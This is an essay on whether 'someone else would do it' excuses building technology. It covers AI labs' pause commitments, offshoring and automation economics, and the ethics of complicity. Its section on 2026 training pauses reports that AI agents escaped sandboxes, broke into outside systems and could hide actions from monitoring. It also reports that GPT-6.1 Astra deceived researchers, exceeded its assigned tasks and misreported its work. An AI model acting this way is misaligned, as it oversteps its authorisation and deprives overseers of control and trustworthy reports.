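The objection is weaker than it sounds, because a person can believe that something will happen eventually and still want it to happen sooner, or want to make money from it. Mechanize openly invites engineers to "accelerate the inevitable". But an engineer who can hasten automation by joining can also delay it, in a small way, by refusing. Mechanize also says that bans and regulation can delay a technology, yet the only options it lists are to hasten the change or to wait for others to make it. Lovely argues that it matters a great deal whether AGI comes in five, 20 or 100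 years, and the Mechanize essay doesn't show that people can't influence the timing.

One researcher's refusal has more influence when fewer people have the same skills. Drago thinks few people can advance AI, and cites a reported billion-dollar offer from Meta to one researcher, who at first declined. If Drago is right, researchers are less replaceable than the rule implies. The offer also shows how much a company will pay to overcome a refusal.

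Mechanize answers those who want delay with its last premise, that full automation would be good. Barnett and colleagues expect material abundance, cures that greatly lengthen life and a burst of new inventions. Drago quotes an earlier article in which Barnett guessed that wages had about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and two in three within 100 years. Mechanize responds that people could live on investments, welfare or charity, and that governments already redistribute a great deal of money although the rich would prefer them not to. Drago replies that governments invest in their people partly because they need them as workers and taxpayers, and that many states that depend on oil revenue have treated their citizens badly. Barnett himself had written that people might lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution.

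The inevitability argument can't settle this disagreement. If automation would probably be good, people have a reason to hurry whether or not it is inevitable. If it could be disastrous, delaying it by 20 years would be valuable even if it is bound to happen eventually.

### Anthropic changes its pause commitment

In 2026, AI developers' conduct began to provide evidence about whether competition leaves them no choice. If it does, a company can be expected to drop any promise to stop even if its rivals continue, keep working as long as they do, and release what it has built. A pause is stronger evidence against this prediction when nothing has yet gone wrong, because after an accident a company may need to stop to protect itself. Giving up a capability is also stronger evidence than releasing it late.

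A 2026 change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy fits the prediction. The company published the policy in 2023 to set out how it would manage catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026, it replaced the policy with a version that has no such unilateral commitment.

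Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

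Anthropic's policy now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference is largest for AI that can do AI research, which the policy defines as a model able to compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic recommends that any company with such a model make a strong case that even a user backed by a leading state could not cause a catastrophe with it. Anthropic itself promises better security research, detailed records of its development work and reports reviewed by at least one outside expert, but does not guarantee how safe the model will be.

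Anthropic was responding to the prospect of a careful developer falling behind reckless ones, a situation that it wrote "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. In the stag hunt, this corresponds to a firm whose estimate of q, the chance that its rival builds, has risen above the threshold. The policy also commits Anthropic to follow the industry-wide recommendations if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the fourth revision since February, still has an appendix for these recommendations. If Anthropic is sincere about this commitment, its payoffs are those of a stag hunt, not a prisoner's dilemma, but nobody can check whether it is until the other developers hold back.

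Competition may not have been the only reason. Anthropic also says that it can't specify in advance which tests would show that a model had crossed a danger threshold, and a promise to stop at a threshold is hard to keep if nobody can say where it is. We don't know whether the company would have kept the old promise, since it never had to choose between that promise and its position in the market.

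### The training pauses

OpenAI's conduct in the summer is harder to reconcile with the rule. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while doing a task OpenAI had set them. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Anthropic, whose test models had also reached outside systems, interrupted some of its training that month.

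In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company then set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had also found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its main safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

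Under a strict version of the competitive argument, a company can't stop while its rivals continue. OpenAI stopped twice within about two months, with no guarantee that anyone would wait for it. Google, Meta and xAI all released new models in August or September, but we can't tell from those releases whether they also slowed their training, because companies finish training a model well before they release it.

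The pauses are consistent with a milder version of the argument, that a company won't stop for long enough to lose its place. The September pause lasted less than a month, and OpenAI spent the time on repairs. It also had selfish reasons to stop. A company whose agents break into other people's computers risks lawsuits, angry customers and new laws, and it can't safely train models that it can't contain. In terms of the two-firm example, the incidents had lowered the payoff from building, at least until the repairs were done. The pauses show that managers can stop a frontier training run at short notice, which some people had doubted, but they are poor evidence that a company would do so because of a danger that hadn't yet embarrassed it.

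### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, a few weeks after GPT-6 Astra. Gangwar (2026), summarising a Wall Street Journal report in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that the company expected the new model to be much better at working without human help, but that in internal tests it ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions outside its assigned tasks. OpenAI gave a milder explanation, saying that the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done.

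This decision came before the public had used the model, which makes it better evidence of restraint than the training pauses. But it followed a summer of incidents caused by similar behaviour, and a model that exceeds its instructions is a worse product and a more dangerous one. Few businesses want to buy an assistant that opens applications without permission and then misreports its work. Commercial caution and concern for the public would have led to the same decision, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

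The delay was short. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after it shelved the earlier version and a few days before Anthropic was due to go public. OpenAI said the new model beat Anthropic's best on a test of long professional tasks, at a fraction of the cost. The Russian-language InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) adds that it was the company's first public model rated "high" for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI development. It was also rated "critical", the most serious level, for computer security risks. OpenAI responded with more monitoring and stricter filters for dangerous requests.

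OpenAI had thus postponed a release and then sold something more capable. It treated the skills behind the July break-in the same way. Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* reports that in early November the company launched a version of GPT-6 Astra for authorised research into software flaws, trained to attack only the targets a researcher is allowed to test. One of its safety tests was based on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI limited who could use the capability and for what, but did not give it up. That may well be a responsible way to use a dangerous skill, since defenders need to find flaws before attackers do.

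Defenders of the rule can reasonably count GPT-6.1 Astra as a success, because something like it was on sale before the end of the year. Critics can reply that the two-month delay was meant to produce a version that followed instructions better. The delay was too short to test Mechanize's warning that those who abstain will fall behind. Testing that warning would require a leading company to stay out of the market until its customers had good reason to leave.

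### Calls for everyone to slow down

If AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, we should expect their leaders to ask for a general slowdown but not to slow down alone. This is roughly what happened. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slower pace in an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier" (2026). Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had also said it would make sense to pace development. The same article describes the two companies as "locked in a heated battle" for business customers.

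Their rivals have some reason to be suspicious, because a slowdown that leaves every company in its present position suits the leaders best. Aumann's point about promises applies here too, since a company that wanted only its rivals to slow down would make the same speeches.

The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in 2026 is voluntary, and a company that breaks it faces only embarrassment, so the accord doesn't solve this problem by itself. It could still help if the companies are in a stag hunt and outsiders can check that they keep to it.

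American developers also point to China, which an accord in Washington cannot bind. The American and Chinese governments' dialogue on AI, which began the same year, at least involves the right rivals. How much it restrains them will depend on whether it leads to a way for each side to check what the other is doing, which the Biological Weapons Convention lacked.

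## Which work moves abroad or to machines, and which stays

Workers have heard the rule as often as companies have. Friedman advised them to master the new thing before somebody else used it to take their jobs. In 2006 the warning was usually about workers in India, and now it is more often about computer programs. Economists listed the most vulnerable jobs nearly twenty years ago, so the warning about India can now be checked against census data on what happened to those jobs.

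### Blinder's list

The most influential list came from Alan Blinder, a Princeton economist and former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve. In *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?*, Blinder (2007) estimated that 22 to 29 per cent of American jobs could move abroad, either then or within a decade or two.

He sorted 817 occupations by asking up to three questions about each. Does the worker have to be at a particular place in the United States, as a dentist or a farmer does? If not, does the worker have to be near colleagues or equipment, as a factory worker does but an editor doesn't? If so, could the whole workplace move abroad?

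| Blinder's category | Examples | Occupations | Workers in 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly offshorable | Programmers, data-entry clerks, actuaries | 59 | 8.2 million |
| Offshorable | Most factory workers, credit analysts | 151 | 20.7 million |
| Non-offshorable | Shipping clerks, oil-field workers | 74 | 8.8 million |
| Highly non-offshorable | Nurses, taxi drivers, professors | 533 | 92.6 million |

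The first two categories contain 28.9 million of the 130.3 million workers, or 22 per cent. Adding the third brings the share to 29 per cent.

Blinder wanted to rank the occupations by formula, using a database that describes what people in each job do. He gave up because the database records, for example, how much a job involves communicating with outsiders, but not whether the worker has to be in the same room as them. Another economist who used a formula had rated lawyers and judges as 96 per cent tradable and data-entry clerks as 7 per cent. So Blinder and a research assistant read the descriptions and scored the jobs by judgement. They put college teaching in the safest category, though Blinder wondered whether they believed it belonged there or only hoped so.

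Blinder found almost no connection between how easily a job could move and the education or pay of the people doing it. In a later study, *Alternative measures of offshorability*, he and Alan Krueger asked workers about their own jobs and again put the movable share at about 25 per cent. Better-educated people held slightly more of the movable jobs. Both findings cast doubt on Friedman's view that education was the best protection.

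Blinder estimated how many jobs could feasibly move abroad. He did not estimate how many actually would, and expected the number to be much smaller. But anyone who believes that whatever can be done will be done has no reason to distinguish between jobs that could move and jobs that will.

### What happened to the jobs

The list predicted job losses poorly. In *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, Ozimek (2019) matched Blinder's scores to census data for 414 occupations and found no relationship between an occupation's score and its growth over the following decade. Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019) quotes a New York Times count of 26 highly offshorable occupations, of which 15 had grown and 11 had shrunk. Employers needed fewer data-entry clerks but more actuaries. Altogether, the 26 occupations lost fewer than 200,000 jobs in ten years.

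Many of the jobs moved to the workers' own homes instead of abroad. The share of employed Americans who worked at home rose from 3.3 per cent in 2000 to 5.2 per cent in 2017, and in the second half of that period it rose most in the occupations Blinder had scored highest. The technology that let a company hire somebody in Bangalore also let it hire somebody working at home in Ohio, who shared its customers' language and habits.

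Ozimek was then the chief economist of Upwork, a website where businesses hire freelancers to work remotely, so his employer stood to gain if people saw remote work as an opportunity instead of a threat. His main comparison uses public data, so anyone can repeat it. We should be more careful with his evidence from Upwork's own records, such as the finding that its American clients hired more freelancers from the United States than from any other country.

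A bigger problem is that job growth can hide offshoring. India's technology and outsourcing industry employs more than five million people, many of whom work for American clients. If American companies wanted much more software, they could hire more programmers both at home and in India. Some of the Indian jobs might otherwise have gone to Americans, but Ozimek's comparison can't show how many. It also can't show whether the data-entry clerks lost their jobs to people abroad or to better software. Still, the comparison is strong evidence against the prediction of mass displacement. Blinder and Krueger's survey also counts against that prediction, since people in movable jobs were no more likely than others to be laid off and earned no less.

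Factory workers did worse. Economists led by Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2016 that competition from Chinese imports eliminated between 2 and 2.4 million American jobs from 1999 to 2011, including jobs at suppliers and in local shops. Factory goods are easy to ship and compare, so a buyer who finds the same chair for less has little reason to stay with the old maker. But a company that moves its accounts department abroad has to explain its business to strangers and catch their mistakes, which uses up part of the saving.

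### Radiologists and two predictions

Forecasters have twice predicted that radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, would soon lose their work. Friedman reported in *The World Is Flat* that some small American hospitals were sending scans to doctors in India and Australia. Scans can be sent as computer files, and Indian doctors earn far less than American ones. But Blinder put doctors in his safest category and cited research in which Frank Levy and Kyoung-Hee Yu called the offshoring of radiology an urban myth.

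The hospitals were mostly buying night cover. Radiologists with American licences, some living abroad, gave a preliminary reading overnight in the United States, and the hospital's own radiologist read the scan again in the morning. A doctor who interprets an American patient's scan generally needs a licence from the patient's state and the hospital's approval, so an Indian radiologist without an American licence could see the scan but couldn't sign the report. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, generally doesn't pay for readings done abroad.

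The second prediction came from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better within five years. He compared radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down. *A New Year’s letter to a young person*, from the economics newsletter Silicon Continent, quotes the whole passage.

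Nine years later, American hospitals were short of radiologists. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that training programmes had offered a record 1,208 places that year, and that radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48 per cent more than in 2015. Hinton told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

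He was right that software would become good at reading images. American regulators have approved hundreds of AI products for radiology, and some match specialists in tests. But a product often does worse at a hospital whose scanners and patients differ from those in its training data. Most products also look for only one problem, such as bleeding in the brain, whereas a radiologist has to notice anything important in the image. Earlier software had also done well in tests but disappointed in clinics. By 2008 American clinics were using computer-aided detection on about three-quarters of older women's screening mammograms. Yet a 2007 study of more than 220,000 women had found that clinics with the software sent about 20 per cent more women for biopsies without clearly finding more cancers.

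Somebody also has to be responsible for mistakes. A hospital that let software sign reports would have to defend the software in court, so most hospitals buy it as an aid and keep paying a doctor to check its output.

Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job. Silicon Continent cites a small 2013 study in which radiologists spent 36 per cent of their time looking at images, and much of the rest advising other doctors, seeing patients and teaching. But if software took over all the reading and nothing else changed, a hospital could treat the same number of patients with 64 per cent as many radiologists. To keep them all employed, the number of patients would have to rise by 56 per cent. Demand for scans has grown a great deal, because the population is older and scanning is faster and easier than it was.

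Radiologists' high pay also reflects their limited supply. Training a radiologist takes at least five years after medical school, and hospitals can't quickly add training places. If students had taken Hinton's advice in 2016, the shortage would now be worse.

### The cost of a reliable system

Most jobs have no licence or long training to protect them, but employers in any trade still have to work out whether a system is reliable enough and what that reliability costs. A system that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will complete ten steps without an error only 60 per cent of the time. Nobody knows in advance which results are wrong, so somebody has to check them all, which can take almost as long as doing the work.

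*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) works through the example of a small bakery. Five bakers each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6 per cent of their time checking by eye that ingredients haven't spoiled. A camera and a trained vision system could in principle do this, saving the owner at most 5 × $48,000 × 0.06, or $14,400 a year in wages.

Svanberg and colleagues took their main engineering costs from a real AI project, which cost $1.765 million to build and about $243,000 a year to maintain. They estimated that even with free data and computing power, a bare-bones system would cost $165,000 up front and then $123,000 a year, and that yearly cost alone is more than eight times what the bakery could save. If the system lasts five years and the owner discounts future money at 5 per cent a year, the saved wages cover the cost of the bare-bones version only at a bakery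 with at least about 55 bakers, and the cost of the full version only at one with at least about 220.

They applied the same reasoning to 414 visual tasks across American business, from inspecting goods to examining patients. At the prices of the time, the tasks worth automating would have accounted for only 23 per cent of the wages firms paid for such work. Under the bare-bones assumptions, the figure rose to 49 per cent.

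These results date from when a firm usually had to pay for its own system. *The Last Mile Problem in AI* distinguishes the cost of training a general model from the cost of customising it for a particular use. The developer of a general-purpose model pays the training cost once and spreads it over millions of customers, many of whom now need little customisation. A bakery can photograph its ingredients with a phone and ask a chatbot about them. In a Goldman Sachs survey described in The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026), 73 per cent of the small-business owners who used AI either used free tools or spent less than $100 a month. At $100 a month, a subscription would cost the bakery $1,200 a year, a twelfth of the $14,400.

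But the bakery is unlikely to save the whole $14,400. Six per cent of five full-time jobs is 12 hours a week, and the bakers spend that time a few seconds at a time, whenever they open a sack or crack an egg. Taking photographs uses up some of those seconds, and a camera can't detect the smell of sour milk. The owner saves cash only by cutting somebody's paid hours. If the bakers use the time to bake more instead, the gain depends on whether the bakery can sell more bread.

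### Partial and full automation

Firms can also automate part of a task. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, point out that it is fairly cheap to make an AI system good and very expensive to make it nearly perfect. A firm may therefore do best to let the system handle the easy cases and keep people for the rest. Li and colleagues estimate that shared systems could automate 24 per cent of the working time of airport screeners, who look for a few kinds of object. For zoologists, who may have to tell more than 250 kinds of animal apart, the estimate is about 6 per cent.

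The results depend heavily on how many firms share a system:

| Who shares the system | Share of pay for visual tasks worth automating | Of which full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Workers in one occupation at one firm | 10.8% | 2.4% |
| The whole economy | 99.6% | 95.8% |

Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the best long-run choice, even when full automation is possible. Their figures support this when each firm builds its own system. When everybody shares a system, nearly all the automation is full, which is closer to Mechanize's forecast. General-purpose models look more like the shared case. But even the economy-wide figure is less than 4 per cent of all American pay, because most work isn't visual. The model also leaves out the difficulty of reorganising a business around a shared system. Newcomers without old routines may manage this sooner than established firms.

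Whether people lose their jobs to AI depends on what other tasks they do. Hampole, Papanikolaou and their co-authors found that firms demand less labour in an occupation when AI can do more of its tasks on average. The loss is smaller if the tasks AI can do are concentrated in one part of the job, because workers can move their effort to the rest. Firms that adopted AI also grew and needed more people, so the overall effect on employment was modest.

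### What firms report

A Federal Reserve (2026) comparison of surveys puts the share of businesses using AI in late 2025 at 18 per cent in one survey and 78 per cent in another. Much of the gap arises because the first survey counts firms and the second counts their employees. If nine shops with ten staff each don't use AI and one company with 910 staff does, 10 per cent of the firms use it, but 91 per cent of the employees work for a firm that does.

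The 18 per cent comes from the Census Bureau's regular business survey. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) reports that the figure stayed between 17 and 20 per cent from December 2025 to May 2026. Large firms have adopted AI faster. Willison calculates from the October release that 40.7 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees now use AI, up from about 30 per cent in February (*The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, 2026). The share is between 21 and 24 per cent among firms with fewer than 50 employees. We can't compare these numbers with those from before November 2025, because the bureau used to ask only about AI in producing goods or services and now asks about any business function.

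Three surveys also covered AI's effect on jobs. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analysed extra questions in the Census survey. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Goldman Sachs surveyed graduates of its training programme for small-business owners, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

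| Survey | Who answered | Firms using AI | Reported effect on jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonney and colleagues | American firms of all sizes, November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% | 2% report reductions |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives | 69% | Nine in ten report no effect in three years |
| Goldman Sachs | 2,473 small-business owners, August 2026 | 86% | Of those using AI, 84% report no change, 6% cuts, 5% additions |

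The Goldman Sachs respondents had taken a business course and are probably keener than most. All three surveys rely on what managers say, and most managers don't like to admit replacing somebody with a program. Still, all three found that cuts have been uncommon. Many firms have also changed little. In the Census data, 57 per cent of the firms that use AI use it in three or fewer parts of the business, and the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used it for an average of an hour and a half a week. Those executives expected AI to reduce their firms' employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three years, while employees expected an increase of 0.5 per cent.

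Asking about cuts also misses the easiest way for a firm to shrink, which is to not replace everyone who leaves. If 150 people leave a company of 1,000 in a year and it hires only 100, it loses 5 per cent of its staff without dismissing anyone. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* found that small firms were about four times as likely to skip a hire because of AI as to lay somebody off. The people who would have been hired may never learn that the firm considered creating a job.

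Firms can also stop buying work from freelancers. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) used company payment records to track spending on AI and on online labour marketplaces such as Upwork. Firms that had relied most on those marketplaces before ChatGPT's release cut that spending and adopted AI faster than others. For each dollar they cut from freelance spending, they spent only about three cents more on AI. Some may have needed less work done, so the ratio doesn't prove that AI did the same work for 3 per cent of the price. The paper measures substitution within firms, and total demand for workers could still be rising. Even so, some of Upwork's freelancers, whom Ozimek presented in 2019 as able to compete with the whole world, now seem to have lost work to software.

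### Young workers

If firms are cutting back on hiring, the effect should appear first among people looking for their first jobs. In "Canaries in the Coal Mine?" (2025), the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen looked for this effect in monthly records from ADP, which runs payrolls for millions of American workers. They compared workers of the same age in occupations AI could affect a great deal, such as software development and customer service, with those in occupations it could affect less.

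After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and didn't appear where they mostly use it to help them do the tasks themselves. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace the textbook knowledge beginners bring more easily than what people learn on the job. In an August 2026 update, they found no widespread displacement, but employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers.

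The Federal Reserve also began raising interest rates sharply in March 2022, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic stopped hiring that year. A tax change the same year made software development more expensive by requiring companies to spread the deduction for it over several years. The study controls for anything that affects all of a firm's workers equally. But a firm in trouble usually stops recruiting before it dismisses experienced staff, which hurts young workers most even if AI plays no part.

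Later events give some support to the AI explanation. Interest rates came down from their peak, and Congress reversed the tax change for domestic research in 2025, yet the gap hasn't closed. But firms that learned to manage with fewer beginners may have seen no reason to go back.

In 2025, Eckhardt and Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation in Washington, tested for job losses using five measures of exposure to AI and found little sign of them in the workforce as a whole. This is compatible with the Stanford result, because workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs are such a small part of the workforce that a 19 per cent gap among them would hardly change the average.

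For these young people, "by you or to you" is poor advice. A 23-year-old programmer may use AI very well and still not find a job, because senior programmers use AI for the work they would have delegated to a beginner.

### More code than products

Software developers adopted AI earlier and more heavily than almost any other profession, so their work should show what happens when one task becomes much faster. In research that MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI tools had increased coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases of finished software by only 30 per cent, and that downloads hadn't risen to match.

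A gap of this size could arise because coding is only part of the work. Suppose that writing code is 36 per cent of the work behind a release, and the rest is deciding what to build, testing it and fixing problems. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, a release takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or 77 per cent, as long as before, so a team can produce 30 per cent more releases. If coding took no time at all, the increase would be only 56 per cent.

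The 36 per cent figure is an illustration, and other explanations are possible. Developers may be writing code that once would not have seemed worth the effort, or the tools may produce longer programs that do the same thing. The limit would also shift if AI learned to do the testing. For now, people who can decide what is worth building and tell whether it works are harder to replace than people who only write code to others' specifications. The flat downloads suggest another limit that better tools may not remove, because users have only so much time for new software.

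### Who does the work afterwards

When a new way of doing a task appears, the same worker may keep doing the task with a better tool, or the work may pass to another worker, a machine or the customer. Friedman's "to you" covers all three of these transfers, although different people gain from each.

A worker who keeps a task and gets a better tool for it gains most while few others have the tool. Once competitors have it too, much of the benefit goes to customers, as the photographer Ken Greer found with digital retouching. When a tool takes over part of a job, workers also need to be good at the rest of the job to gain. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, modelled office jobs that language models can partly do. In their model, people who specialise in processing information leave those jobs and earn less, while people who are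 better at dealing with customers or coordinating others stay and earn more.

If the work goes to another worker, that person gains a job and the employer usually saves money. A programmer in Bangalore who gets the work is on the "by you" side of the rule, though American debates about offshoring tend to count only the loss. AI can make such moves easier. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who received AI suggestions while talking to customers. The agents resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average, and the least experienced improved the most. An employer that can bring beginners up to standard quickly has less reason to pay for experience, wherever the beginners live.

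When a machine takes over a task, its owner and supplier gain first, and customers gain if competition lowers prices. The worker may move to other tasks or have to leave. In *AI, Output, and Employment*, Johnston and Makridis (2026) found that a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to AI raised output by 7 per cent. Employment rose by 4 per cent where AI probably needs a person to work with it, and didn't change significantly where it can work alone. Their results also suggest that a smaller share of income is going to workers, so people can keep their jobs and still miss out on most of the value the machine adds.

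Customers have been taking over paid work for a long time. American banks kept hiring tellers for decades after installing cash machines, because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. The number of tellers fell only after 2010, by about a third, when customers began banking on their phones. This saves the bank a wage and the customer a trip, but the customer does the teller's work unpaid.

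AI extends this to services that used to require training, such as drafting a contract or translating a letter. In the PYMNTS survey, small firms that often used AI estimated that they saved the equivalent of 16 per cent of their revenue by not paying for outside help, and lost 7 per cent because their own customers used AI instead of paying them. A translator whose clients now use a chatbot, rather than a rival translator, won't get them back by learning to use the chatbot. Some may return when the translation goes wrong, since 14 per cent of the firms surveyed already earn money by correcting AI's output.

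## Whether "someone else would do it" justifies doing it

A company whose software puts translators out of work can reply that another company would have sold the same software. That may be a correct forecast, but a forecast doesn't tell us whether the company was entitled to sell it. Getting from one to the other takes an argument with four steps:

1. If I don't build this, someone else will.
2. So the harm it causes will happen whether or not I build it.
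3. Building something harmful is wrong only if it makes things worse than they would otherwise have been.
4. So it isn't wrong for me to build it.

Step 1 applies the rule to one case. Step 2 follows only if the other person would build the same thing just as soon and with the same results. People usually leave out step 3, the premise that only the difference you make counts. That is a moral claim, so no evidence about technology can prove it.

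As a general principle, step 3 excuses too much. Suppose a hitman is about to shoot someone, and you shoot the victim a moment earlier. You have made almost no difference, but you have still committed murder. The example comes from *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), in which the careers charity 80,000 Hours withdrew some of its earlier advice. The philosopher Jonathan Glover had made a similar point in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). Someone is always willing to work as a contract killer or a police torturer, so if the argument were sound, it would also excuse people who took those jobs.

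### George and the weapons laboratory

Most real cases are less clear than murder. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart, Bernard Williams imagined a chemist called George who has just finished his doctorate and can't find a job. George's health is poor, his wife has to work to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that if he refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and will probably push the research along faster.

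A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, should apparently tell George to accept, because his family would be better off and the research would go a little more slowly. Williams traced this answer to what he called negative responsibility, the idea that we are as responsible for what we fail to prevent as for what we do ourselves.

Glover was sympathetic to consequentialism but thought this calculation left a lot out. A scientist who refuses the job may find useful work elsewhere that the keener candidate might never have looked for. Refusing on principle can also make weapons research a little less respectable among colleagues, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against that research without seeming a hypocrite. Someone who takes the job intending to work slowly has to deceive his employers every day, and may find it hard to stay honest in the rest of his life.

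Williams doubted that such effects would change the answer. George is not a public figure, and other chemists have probably already made up their minds. Glover conceded that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do best to accept. A refusal also influences other people only if they know the reason for it, and Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos did not know his.

### Integrity

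Williams thought George would be right to refuse, even if refusing had slightly worse results. In his view, each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. George may have built his life partly around his opposition to these weapons. If he has to set that opposition aside whenever somebody else is ready to do worse, other people's plans determine how he lives, and Williams called this an attack on George's integrity.

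Williams thought other considerations could sometimes outweigh integrity. In his companion case, a traveller called Jim finds soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots one. Williams supposed that Jim should probably do it, though he objected to treating the answer as obvious. Jim would save nineteen particular people who are begging him to accept, whereas George would only slow down a research programme by some unknown amount.

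Glover replied that people who keep their own hands clean often leave others to suffer for it. He thought we confuse admiring a person with approving of what they do. If Jim simply couldn't bring himself to shoot, he would be showing a fine trait, though one that was too strong in him. But we would think much less of him if he explained that he had read Williams and was preserving his integrity by letting nineteen people die whom he could have saved.

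Integrity also gives people no reason to refuse work they don't object to. MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, points out that many people choosing a career have no deep commitment against the jobs on offer. He adds that a commitment can even require distasteful work, as when Friedrich Engels took a job he hated in a capitalist firm to support Karl Marx. So George may be right to refuse on grounds of integrity, but those grounds don't make it wrong for his keener rival to accept.

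### Complicity

The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people who intentionally take part in a wrong are accountable for what the group does, whether or not their own part made any difference. This reasoning applies to both chemists. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* illustrates it with the bomber crews who set fire to Dresden in 1945. One airman may have had no effect on the number of dead, but something would be wrong with him if he therefore didn't care what had happened. Gardner, in *Complicity and Causality*, argues instead that accomplices do make a difference to the world, through the people they help.

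If Kutz is right, step 3 is false, because taking part can be wrong even when it changes nothing. But it doesn't follow that taking part is always wrong. Oskar Schindler ran factories that supplied the German army and used the money to save about 1,200 Jews. MacAskill argues that anyone who objects to working for a harmful organisation has to explain why we admire Schindler. The most natural explanation is that complicity counts against an act but a large enough benefit can outweigh it.

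### If everyone reasons this way

Kutz also writes that if people are responsible only for the effects they have individually, nobody is accountable when many people together cause a great harm but none of them makes a difference to it.

Glover imagines a village where 100 armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch. The next week, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every villager's bowl, which holds 100 beans. No bandit now noticeably harms any villager, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concluded that where harm accumulates bit by bit, each person is responsible for a share of it. He didn't apply this to cases with a sharp threshold, such as an election, where an extra vote for a candidate who has already won changes nothing.

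Building a technology has some features of both. Once somebody has a working version, another builder may be as superfluous as the extra vote. But how soon the first version works depends on how many people are trying. In the earlier example of 20 laboratories, one refusal delayed the technology by about seven weeks on average. Ten refusals would delay it by about two and a half years, even though each of the ten laboratories could truthfully say that its own refusal would achieve very little.

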